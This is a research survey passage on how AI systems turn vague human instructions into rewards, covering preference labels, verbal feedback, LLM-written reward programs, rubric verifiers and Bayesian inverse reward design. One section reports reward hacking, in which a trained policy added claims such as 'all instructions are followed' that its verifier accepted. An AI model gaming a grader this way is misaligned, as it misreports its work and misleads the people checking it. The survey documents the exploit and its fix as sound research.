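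Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time over the original GPT-3's, and 71% of the time over those of a GPT-3 given helpful examples in its prompt. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Labellers who had produced no training data had similar preferences, so the model had not learned only the tastes of the small team that trained it. But these new labellers were also guessing what strangers intended, so their approval is only indirect evidence that users got what they wanted.

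Comparing InstructGPT with models trained on public collections of language tasks gives better support for using judgments. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to two such models 78% and 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues think this is partly because the public collections consist of tasks that a program can easily score, such as classification and question answering. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Most of the customers' requests had no automatic test of success, but human judgment still provided a reward.

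The labelling instructions also influenced which habits the reward encouraged. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT produced an answer that the result could not be predicted accurately. The researchers suspect this hedging arose partly because they told labellers to reward modesty about what one knows.

Collecting judgments from the people who made the requests avoids having to guess at strangers' intentions. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model directly on ordinary interactions between users and language models. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one response drew on stored facts about the user and the other did not. A language model given the query, the stored facts and both responses predicted the user's clear preferences only 59.6%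 of the time, while a reward model trained on other users' choices reached 72.8%. This suggests that outside judges can miss what users want even when they have plenty of background, though the comparisons all concern the use of personal facts, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of request.

### Marking moments within an episode

People can easily compare two responses from a language model because it can answer the same prompt twice. A robot would need someone to reset the room between attempts. Abramson and colleagues at DeepMind faced this problem in the Playhouse, a simulated house where a person gives an agent instructions or asks it questions for five minutes. Each episode had its own room, conversation and tasks. The researchers found whole episodes too dissimilar to compare, so they asked people to compare moments within an episode instead.

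The agent first learned by imitating recordings of people playing both roles. Raters then watched videos of episodes and clicked wherever they noticed clear progress towards the current instruction or a clear mistake. If the instruction was to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, picking up the roll earned a positive mark and dropping it on the floor earned a negative one. Raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode.

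The researchers treated each mark as a comparison. A positive mark between an earlier and a later moment means the rater prefers the later one, and a negative mark means the opposite. They trained a network to give each moment t a utility U(t), based on everything the agent had observed up to then, including the conversation, and fitted these utilities to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model. They left out pairs of moments with both kinds of mark in between. To show the network more failures, they also paired some videos with instructions from other episodes. RoboReward later used a similar method.

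The reward at each step is the change in utility, U(t+1) − U(t). These changes add up to the utility at the end minus the utility at the start. If picking up the tissue roll adds 0.8 and dropping it subtracts 0.8, an agent gains nothing by repeating the two. A reward of 1 for every positive mark would have encouraged this repetition. The marks also show where progress happened, whereas the robot reward models that label video frames by elapsed time rely on progress being steady.

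In live tests, people gave the trained agent an average of 3.5 instructions per episode and judged 89% of interactions successful. Abramson and colleagues report this as 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another. The agent did significantly better than an agent trained only by imitation.

The researchers also trained an agent on programmed rewards for six kinds of task, such as lifting an object or counting. It did well on scripted versions of those tasks, but people rated it poorly on 162 scenarios taken from real interactions. This is direct evidence that a programmed reward can be accurate for its own task without preparing an agent for the ways people phrase requests, though six kinds of task is a narrow range for training.

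During reinforcement learning, the agent practised with recordings of people's instructions. A recording can't answer a question, so the agent couldn't learn that asking what "near" meant might help. Abramson and colleagues also warn that raters tend to judge what is happening at that moment. If they usually mark a certain step as a mistake, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

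### Feedback in words

A person's choice between two attempts carries at most one bit of information. It doesn't show which part of an attempt was good, or what would have been better than either attempt. A comment can provide both kinds of information, if a program can turn it into reward.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, treat the sentiment of a comment as evidence about reward. In their game, a learner steers a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only a teacher can see the values, and after each round the teacher sends the learner messages. The model assumes that

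sentiment ≈ f · w

where w lists the unknown value of each feature, such as being yellow, and f records which features the comment is about. Working out f depends on the type of comment. "Good job" refers to whatever the robot has just collected. "Top left would have been better" refers to the objects in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" refers to yellow objects wherever they are. With a sentiment score of −16, the last comment lowers the estimated value of yellow. Each new comment updates the estimates by Bayes' rule.

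The researchers collected messages from 104 human pairs, then paired 148 new teachers with one of three artificial learners. Scores are percentages of the best possible result, averaged over ten rounds. The literal version of the model scored 34.7, and a neural network trained on the earlier conversations scored 35.0. A "pragmatic" version scored 42.8, close to the 44.3 of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. Two added assumptions account for the pragmatic version's gain over the literal one. The first is that naming something without comment, as in "pink circles", is praise, and the second is that features the teacher doesn't mention matter less.

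A single sentiment score can't represent a comment such as "the start is good, but the end is bad". Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, use a language model to turn a comment into labels for individual states. The language model receives the comment, the path the agent took and the positions of landmarks. It can use the comment "Go above the clock" to label the square above the clock as good, even if the agent has never been there. The method then updates the reward model with these labels, and the agent tries again.

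In the main experiment, 26 people gave 772 pieces of feedback to agents that had to follow a hidden ten-step path across a grid containing household objects. One comment cut the number of wrong steps by 42%. This was a bigger improvement than agents made when given the true reward for every square they had visited, because comments could refer to squares they had not visited. After four comments, 25.5% of agents followed the path perfectly. None did after four comparisons, or after four comments when the agent used only their overall sentiment.

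These results depended on telling people how to write their comments. The researchers asked them to describe positions relative to the furniture and not to mention earlier attempts or the path itself, which only the people could see. Without these guidelines, people wrote comments such as "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which were useless to an agent that didn't know where either was. With unguided comments, no agent learned the whole path, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those with comparisons (p = 0.55). When the researchers reran the guided comments through other language models, the share of perfect paths ranged from 9.8% with GPT-3.5 to 31.4% with the best model.

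Using comments saved interactions but not necessarily people's time, since comments averaged 17 words and a comparison takes one click. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found similar savings with ten comments on a simulated robot arm and on a Rubik's cube, but one of the researchers wrote the comments for the arm.

For language models, comments can help train the reward model itself. Some reward models write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Because there are only two options, they can choose correctly for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from leading models of 2025. Rewarding a model both for choosing correctly and for matching the main points of human critiques made its choices more accurate than rewarding correct choices alone. Human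 critiques are expensive, so the researchers trained another model to predict the critique reward where no human critique was available.

In both studies, the researchers gave people the goal. Teachers in the shape game could see the points, and evaluators in the grid experiment could see the path. The results show that words can convey a known goal efficiently, but neither study tested people who were still deciding what they wanted.

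### Whether there is a preference to report

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, object that annotators may have no settled preference to report. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion and often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In one dataset, the same person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another, someone gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two wordings of the same request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Across that dataset, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points for 16.7% of pairs of requests with equivalent meanings.

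Averaging over many people removes such errors only if they are random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, and that leaving them out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link may be partly an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

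In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people picked the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice, but on some trials the page showed them the response they had rejected instead. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because people may forget a text they had good reason to prefer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

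Ghafouri and colleagues still expect human judgments to be reliable when annotators share an understanding of the criterion, already have a stable view, and can express it through the interface. The question of whether a tissue roll is on the bathtub meets these conditions much better than the question of whether an answer about a politician is suitably neutral. Reliability also depends on the strength of the preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called one response much better, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. They were judging answers to their own queries, so misreading a stranger's intent can't explain the changes. Labels on close calls also have a large effect on training. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs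 that a reward model scored closest, the model almost stopped separating good responses from bad ones, whereas reversing the clearest 30% did much less damage.

The objection is most serious when a user can't say what she wants, which is also when judgments seemed most useful. If she knows what she wants but the details are hard to put into words, as with the cup, showing her two drafts helps. If she hasn't yet formed a wish, her choice may depend on the order of the drafts or the wording of the question.

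One reply is that an unstable preference can still be informative. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a reward model can learn a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from weighing real considerations differently, but not when people have no view or respond to features that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options.

Another reply is to help people form their preferences before recording them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that shows a user varied examples of an agent's behaviour and asks for comments. A language model then suggests which features the user seems to care about and which others she might consider, and she can revise her view. The whole conversation goes to a language model that acts as her personal reward function. In two studies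 with 30 participants in total, one on respectful behaviour and one on dilemmas for self-driving cars, the system predicted people's judgments 9–12% more accurately than a similar system without the reflection. However, participants made the test judgments after the conversation, so it may have shaped those judgments.

If a conversation can change what people want, matching their final judgments is not enough to show that the conversation helped them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes asking whether people still endorse the outcome when they look back on it, which would catch choices they come to regret. But the answer depends on when people are asked, and someone whom an assistant has talked into a preference may endorse the outcome because of that persuasion. *DiscoverLLM* avoids the problem by assuming that an assistant can only bring out wishes a user is already disposed to have.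 *DiscoverLLM* also acknowledges that real users may start with no direction at all, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

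## Writing the instruction out as code or a checklist

A reward model trained on comparisons learns its annotators' interpretations of an instruction, but nobody can see those interpretations by looking at the network. If the model scores reports as though "make this report shorter" meant one page, the only evidence is the scores. A language model can instead write out an interpretation, either as a program that computes the reward or as a list of criteria for a response to meet. The user can then read and correct it before training begins.

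For example, one person watching a simulated robot arm complained, "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." *ROSETTA*, a system that turns such remarks into reward code, generated code that subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever a measured speed exceeds 0.02. The person specified neither number. A learned reward model would also have to separate fast from slow, but in the program the threshold is a number that anyone who reads code can find and change.

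### Drafting, testing and revising a reward program

Eureka, a 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, established the usual procedure. A language model receives a description of the task and the simulated environment's source code, which contains the quantities a reward program can use, such as positions and speeds. The model drafts reward programs, and reinforcement learning trains policies on them in simulation. The model then receives a summary of how training went and revises the code. Training new policies in every round is slow. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a later system, CARD, that revises the code without training new policies each round.

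The aim is to find the reward program R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that results from training on R and the fitness function F measures how well that policy did. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRACE* that Eureka assumes access to the true reward when it evaluates its drafts. This assumption is reasonable if someone has already defined success and wants a reward that is easier to learn from, such as one that also gives points for getting closer to a target. With an ambiguous instruction, nobody has defined success, so there is no F to test the drafts against.

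Without that test, a plausible draft can contain requirements that nobody intended. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) asked a language model to write a reward for a simulated walking robot and used the result unrevised. The model chose the right three quantities: forward speed, upright posture and torso height. But its program penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, although the task allows both.

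Sapora and colleagues replace the missing test with demonstrations. Their language model compares states from an expert's recordings with states from random behaviour, and writes a readable Python function that should score the expert's states higher. The model then revises the code using the states that the function scores incorrectly. As in AGILE, the policy's own attempts then provide new failures for another round. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, policies trained this way averaged 5,707 or 6,085 points, depending on the language model, against 6,239 for policies trained on the true reward. On Walker, a two-legged robot, the gap was larger, with 2,072 or 2,229 against 2,675. The language model had no description of the task in these experiments, so the choice of demonstrations defined it.

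### From a loose remark to a program

*ROSETTA* deals with people who change their minds. A person watches the current policy and makes one remark, and the system must immediately produce a better policy. The next remark may add to the first or contradict it. The fitness function here is the person's satisfaction, which changes from one remark to the next.

The system has three steps. The first, *grounding*, works out what the remark refers to. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives images and data from the last attempt along with the earlier remarks, and restates the new remark in full. One person, who had earlier asked for the robot to start further back, said "no, get it to the center". "It" is the ball, "the center" is the centre of the target, and "no" rejects the robot's performance but not its goal. GPT-4o restates the remark to explain that the robot failed to push the ball to the centre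 and should do so while still starting further back.

In the second step, GPT-4o plans a sequence of stages and decides what to reward in each. For the request "nestle the ball into the bin", it plans a stage that rewards placing the ball in a corner of the bin, within a tight tolerance. In the third step, another OpenAI model, o1-mini, turns the plan into code, runs it to find errors, and answers review questions on topics such as geometry. This produces several variants of the reward program. The system trains policies on some of them, and the person picks a favourite from videos of the results.

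The grounding step reveals some decisions that would otherwise be hidden. When someone asked for light-coloured items in one bin and dark ones in the other, the model put a baseball with a tennis ball, and an apple with an orange. It's debatable whether an orange is dark, but the restated request shows how the model classified it. In this case, the person was fully satisfied.

Across 116 remarks in 35 sequences, people preferred the new policy to the previous one 86% of the time. For remarks that depended on context, removing the grounding step lowered this share from 84.6% to 70%. The policies still often passed the programs' own tests, because the later steps tended to ignore an unclear remark and return the old reward almost unchanged.

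People picked the policy with the highest success rate only 66% of the time. One person asked the robot to push a ball on the table next to a bin, and chose a policy that nudged the ball feebly and had a success rate of zero. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and put it down in the right place. The person cared more about the pushing than about where the ball ended up, which was not clear from the instruction.

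The 86% figure partly reflects this final choice, so it measures the code combined with human judgment of behaviour. The comparison with older systems also needs care, because the researchers gave Eureka and a similar system, Text2Reward, one round each, though both are designed to improve over several. *ROSETTA* did better overall, but the older systems did as well or better on the quarter of remarks that corrected the robot without changing its task.

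Readable code helps only if someone reads it. One program set the gripper's target ten centimetres too high, but the policy happened to learn the task anyway. The next program copied the offset, and the robot repeatedly failed to reach the apple it was supposed to pick up. The researchers also ruled out some requests in advance, such as pausing two centimetres above a ball and then continuing down. The program had no record of earlier moments, so the most successful policies paused above the ball and stayed there.

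### How a task is done

People often care about the order and manner in which an agent works as well as the result. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, show that an ordinary reward r(s, a), which depends only on the current state and action, can't express some of these wishes. They divide the task into subtasks and use two rewards:

- r_H(o⁻, s, o) scores the choice of subtask o in state s, given that the previous subtask was o⁻.
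- r_L(s, o, a) scores action a in state s while the agent is carrying out subtask o.

In one simulated kitchen, the agent had to move apples and eggs to a sink, alternate between the two, and keep away from a stool whenever it was fetching or carrying an egg. The state didn't record what the agent had delivered last, so an ordinary reward program couldn't reward alternation. Some programs referred to variables that didn't exist, and others used the agent's position as a proxy for its last delivery. The state also didn't show what the agent was on its way to do, so the programs penalised being near the stool only when the agent picked something up or put it down. As a result, the agent didn't learn to avoid the stool.

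GPT-4o wrote both kinds of reward program from English descriptions. The table shows the share of trained policies that fully met the stated preferences, counting only reward programs that still led the agent to complete its task.

| Simulated task | One reward | Separate rewards for choosing and doing subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Moving apples and eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
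| Making a salad in a preferred order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

An ordinary reward could in principle have expressed the salad preference, but the code is intricate and only one draft got it right. Thirty people who watched videos of the rescue and salad tasks agreed that the two-level rewards worked better. They rated how well the agent followed the description on a five-point scale, giving the salad policies 4.47 with two-level rewards and 1.70 with a single reward.

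Newer models would probably make fewer coding errors than GPT-4o, but no model can use a variable that the environment doesn't provide. The experiment tested the form of the reward more than the interpretation of a vague request, because the researchers had already defined the subtasks and, for the two-level version, separated wishes about order from wishes about manner. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* observes that reward programs remove the difficulty of predicting a reward but add the difficulty of breaking down the task and getting reliable information about its state. A simulator can report an egg's position, but there is no ready-made variable for whether a doctor's explanation is clear.

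### Weighted criteria for a single prompt

A *rubric* gets around the missing variable by stating each criterion in words. A *verifier*, usually another language model, then judges whether a response meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write a separate rubric for every prompt and compute the reward as

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria. An invented rubric for "make this report shorter" shows the arithmetic:

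| Criterion | Weight | One-page version | Trimmed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits on one page | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Keeps every finding | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Contains no repetition | 2 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **(5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7** | **(3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5** |

Swapping the first two weights gives the one-page version 0.5 and the trimmed version 0.7, so whoever sets the weights chooses between the two readings of the request. That choice is easy to see and dispute, but the rubric doesn't record how many users would agree with it.

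Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, aiming for 7 to 20 criteria each. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these categories 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o mini as the verifier.

They also tried giving the verifier the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the weighted sum. Readers can still see the criteria but not how the verifier combines them, so this method loses some of the transparency that motivated the rubric. The exact weights may matter little. When they removed the importance labels in one experiment, the trained model's score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

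That experiment used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. In another comparison on HealthBench, a model trained on a verifier's overall impression of each response scored 23.9%. Training with rubrics raised this to 32.0%, and giving the verifier an expert-approved reference answer without a rubric raised it almost as much, to 31.7%. Training with rubrics that a language model wrote with the reference answer in view gave 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by people. So a model can write useful criteria, especially when it has a good answer to work from. The benchmark also scores responses against rubrics, which probably favours models trained on them.

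### Who writes the criteria and who checks them

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) relied more heavily on people. Experts wrote 1,645 test conversations and a rubric for each. Whoever wrote a rubric had also written the request, and so knew what it meant, unlike InstructGPT's labellers. Training needed far more rubrics, so the researchers used thousands of expert examples to teach a language model to write them. This raised the model's F1 score for matching the experts' criteria from 0.639 to 0.790, where 1 is a perfect match.

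They trained the verifier separately. Experts marked whether each response met each criterion and explained why. The verifier, a copy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, first learned to imitate these assessments on about 5,000 prompts. On about 14,000 more, its reward for each response was the share of its verdicts that matched the expert's. Its agreement with people rose from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which scored 0.723.

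Training another copy of Llama 4 Maverick on this verifier's judgments raised the share of test responses that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%. On MultiChallenge, an outside test of long conversations, the score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. The 6.7-point gain on the researchers' own test relies on grading by o3-mini, which often disagreed with people about individual criteria.

Early in training, the policy learned to add statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the verifier tended to accept them as true. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. One required a response without artifacts such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other required a complete last sentence. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments.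 The written criteria made the fix simple, but the researchers had to notice the exploit first.

Another choice is whether to reward partial success. He et al. gave a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise. The model trained this way averaged 58.1% on their test, against 53.6% for one trained with a reward equal to the share of criteria met. The test also requires every criterion to be met, which favours the strict reward. Training with the fractional reward gave better results on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, at 64.4% against 56.4%, but on single complex requests the score fell to 49.8%, below the 60.7% the model had scored before training.

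*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) explains why both choices have drawbacks. A weak model rarely meets every criterion, so a strict reward gives it little to learn from. If it independently meets each of seven criteria 70% of the time, it meets all seven only about 8% of the time. A fractional reward gives more frequent feedback, but two responses that fail in different ways can get the same score. The paper's remedy is to predict which words in a response are responsible for meeting or breaking each criterion, and to apply the reward or penalty to those words.

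According to He and colleagues, work such as *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) uses checklists mainly to produce preference data for training, rather than feeding the verifier's verdicts directly into reinforcement learning. Either way, the checklist still has to reflect what the user wanted.

### Inventing requirements or leaving gaps

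He and colleagues told their experts to avoid prompts with ambiguous intentions. Their results therefore show how well rubrics work when a careful reader can get the criteria from the request. When a request is underspecified, the person or model writing the rubric must either add requirements the user didn't state or leave out things the user may care about.

Gunjal and colleagues want rubrics to cover accuracy, logic, completeness, style and safety, even when the prompt doesn't mention them. One of their science questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and requests an explanation and examples. Its rubric includes an optional criterion that gives credit for additional examples or more detail about how dissolving works. This would push the model towards a longer answer even if the user wanted a brief one.

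The additions helped on HealthBench, where a model trained only on essential criteria scored 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for one trained on the full rubrics. But medicine has professional standards for what a complete answer should contain, and the rubric writer had a reference answer to consult. A request to shorten a report comes with neither, and the user may want the report to be less complete.

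Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, are stricter about additions. They study agents that operate phones and computers through the screen, and observe that verifiers can reject successful attempts by enforcing requirements nobody stated. In their system, the model writes zero to two criteria for each particular instruction, and each criterion must rest on an explicit phrase, value or constraint in the user's words. In one example, the user asked for text at the top of a note, and the agent put it below the existing content. Other verifiers passed the attempt because the text was there, but a criterion based on the words "to the top" caught the error.

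These grounded criteria make up only half of the rubric. The other half comes from a fixed bank, which includes common pitfalls and special rules that the user never mentioned. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the bank from recordings of successful and failed attempts, and it covers eight kinds of task, such as deleting files or sending messages. Xiong and colleagues thus allow unstated requirements in the criteria shared by all instructions of the same kind, but not in those written for each instruction.

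Both halves helped about equally in a test on 1,409 recorded attempts. With one verifier model, the F1 score for identifying successes was 80.7 without a rubric, 84.6 with either half alone, and 86.6 with both. Averaged over eight verifier models, the full method identified 86.5% of successful attempts. OS-Themis, a method that leaves the criteria to the verifier's reasoning, identified 75.5%, which fits the complaint about excessive strictness.

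The evidence from training is weaker. An agent trained with these rubrics completed 23.9% of its tasks, up from 19.7% before training, while an agent trained with the best competing reward completed 23.1%. If the test covered all 117 tasks in the environment, the difference between the two agents is one task. The rubric bank was also built partly from recordings made in the same environment.

Limiting criteria to the user's words works best when those words contain what matters, as "to the top" did. It would fail the shop owner who asked for a payment retry, because she didn't say that each customer should pay only once. A generator told to cover everything might include that requirement, but probably along with others she would reject. If she read the rubric, she could delete those, but she probably wouldn't notice that a rule about double charges was missing. A rubric writer would have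 to find that rule in her request logs.

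## Treating the instruction as evidence about a hidden reward

A reward program or rubric gives zero weight to anything it leaves out, as if the user didn't care about it. But the shop owner who didn't mention double charges was thinking of a payment that had failed. When a payment has failed, a plain retry is right whether or not she minds double charges, so her request isn't evidence that she doesn't mind them.

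This suggests a different way to use an instruction. The reward belongs to the user, and her words are a clue to it. The agent considers which rewards would have made her likely to say these words in this situation, gives each a probability, and takes the remaining uncertainty into account when it acts. If θ is the hidden reward and u the words, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | u, situation) ∝ P(u | θ, situation) · P(θ)

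where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(θ) is how plausible a reward was before the user spoke. P(u | θ, situation) is the *speaker model*, the probability that a user with reward θ would choose these words. The inference is only as good as this model.

### A programmed reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning even to a reward that someone has written out in numbers. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that optimises this reward literally may drive through lava.

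Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that a designer probably writes a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. Let w* be the weights of the true reward, w̃ the weights she wrote down, and M̃ the environment she was thinking of. Then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃ )

where β expresses how good a designer the robot takes her to be. The robot uses Bayes' rule to turn this into probabilities for w*. Because M̃ contains no lava, a true reward that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it explain Alice's choice equally well. Her weights on dirt and grass are informative, but the missing weight on lava is not.

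An exact calculation requires comparing w̃ with every other reward Alice could have written and planning the robot's behaviour under each. One approximation is to compute the robot's behaviour in M̃ under w̃, pretend that Alice demonstrated it β times, and run inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

A robot that is unsure whether lava is harmful may still cross it. In an invented example, crossing earns 10 points if lava is harmless and −10 if it is harmful, while going round earns 8 either way. If the robot assigns a 5% chance to harm, crossing has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9, so it will cross if it maximises expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample plausible rewards and choose the path with the best worst case. Crossing could earn −10 and going round always earns 8, so the robot goes round.

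"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Robots using the method reliably avoided the lava when they had a direct indicator of each type of terrain. They also largely avoided it when they had only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava detector. Both these robots and ones that took the given reward literally did much worse when a classifier had already sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was likely to label some lava as a target.

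The same caution makes the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also needs a candidate reward that reasonably approximates the true one, so it could protect the shop's customers only if some candidate penalised double charges. The researchers generated the written rewards themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the formula describes the mistakes real designers make.

A designer can give more evidence by considering more situations. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, and the method infers one common reward from all of them. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a language model prompt as a proxy for the true reward, which is the user's intent. The prompt omits a good deal, including the alternatives the user rejected and why.

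### Why the speaker chose these words

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to *pragmatics*, the study of how listeners infer more than the literal meaning of an utterance. Listeners compare the speaker's words with others the speaker could have used. For example, "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

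Lin and colleagues use this idea to infer a traveller's preferences both from the flight she asks for and from her way of referring to it. Their speaker model combines two reasons for choosing words:

P(u | θ, options) = α · P_action(u | θ, options) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

The action term is high for words that would lead a listener to book the best flight among the current options. The description term is high for words that describe what the traveller likes in general. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much she focuses on the current booking.

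In an invented example, a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive of the three offered. The listener starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the traveller likes JetBlue, or she likes expensive flights. She would want the same flight in either case, so the action term is 0.5 for both. But someone who likes JetBlue is more likely to mention the airline. The table uses α = 0.5.

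| Hypothesis | Action term | Description term | Combined | Probability after hearing "the JetBlue flight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Likes expensive flights | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Dividing each combined value by their sum, 0.85, gives the probabilities. The action term alone would leave both hypotheses at 0.5. The listener books the same flight either way, but the difference in probabilities matters when it books the next one without instructions.

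Suppose the JetBlue flight is the cheapest on the next trip, and the traveller asks for it again. Someone who liked expensive flights would want a different one, so the action term for that hypothesis drops to 0 and its combined value drops to 0.05. Starting from the previous probabilities, the listener is now about 95% sure that she likes JetBlue. This time most of the evidence comes from the flight she chose.

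To test the model, Lin and colleagues collected a dataset called FlightPref, in which pairs of crowd workers played a customer and an assistant. Only the customer saw the preferences, which were eight weights on features such as airline and price. In each round after the first, the assistant could book one of three flights or ask the customer to describe the one she wanted. A correct booking added 25 points, a wrong one subtracted 100 and asking subtracted 20, so customers had a reason to give information that would help in later rounds. The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances. Some identified a single flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), some listed general likes and dislikes, and many did a little of both, such as "one stop that is short".

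The researchers then used each model's inferred preferences to choose from new sets of three flights, and measured how often the choice was the best one. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| Model | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Action term only | 52.8% |
| Description term only | 57.8% |
| Both terms | 59.1% |
| Reward predicted directly from the words, two versions | 53.6% and 52.7% |

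Lin and colleagues report a relative gain of 12%, from 52.8% to 59.1%. Most of it comes from treating the wording as evidence about general preferences, since adding the action term to the description term contributes only 1.3 points. The pragmatic step also helps. The two versions in the last row, which didn't calculate how likely the speaker was to choose these words over others, did about as badly as the model with only the action term.

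The two kinds of evidence help at different times. The wording is most useful when the listener has heard little, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences first. Later they repeat themselves, but each new set of flights still reveals another trade-off. A model that always used the better term in each round would have reached 62.9%, so the fixed mixture leaves room for improvement.

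These figures may be higher than the method would achieve with ordinary travellers. The test used the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated best. The customers also worked from a displayed list of weights, while someone booking her own flight may not know how much she would pay to avoid a stop.

### How far ahead the speaker is thinking

Lin and colleagues fixed α at 0.5, but speakers look further ahead in some situations than in others. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) study this in *How to talk so AI will learn*, using the example of a guide who advises mushroom pickers. An *instruction*, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", names an action. A *description*, such as "green mushrooms are worth 2 points", states part of the reward function.

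The *horizon* H is the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the advice. The model assumes that the speaker chooses words to maximise

(1/H) · (reward from the present choice) + (1 − 1/H) · (average reward from a future choice)

Only the mushrooms in view count at a horizon of 1, while future choices get three quarters of the weight at a horizon of 4. In simulations, instructions worked best at short horizons because they can always single out the best mushroom in view. Descriptions worked better at longer horizons because an instruction to take a spotted red mushroom doesn't help in a patch that has none.

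Real speakers adapted in much the same way. In an online experiment, 99 people gave 2,772 pieces of advice to tourists who would visit one, two or four patches of mushrooms. The advisers saw only the first patch and chose their advice from menus. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others.

The researchers then gave this advice to several simulated listeners and calculated how well each would choose in other patches. The highest possible average is 1.75 points.

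| How the listener treats the advice | Average reward in other patches |
|---|---|
| Takes it literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon along with the reward | 0.94 |

The listener that infers the horizon uses the type of advice as a clue. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking about the present patch, so the listener generalises cautiously, while a description suggests a longer horizon. This listener did slightly better than the one that knew the true horizon, and Sumers and colleagues attribute this to people not following the theory exactly.

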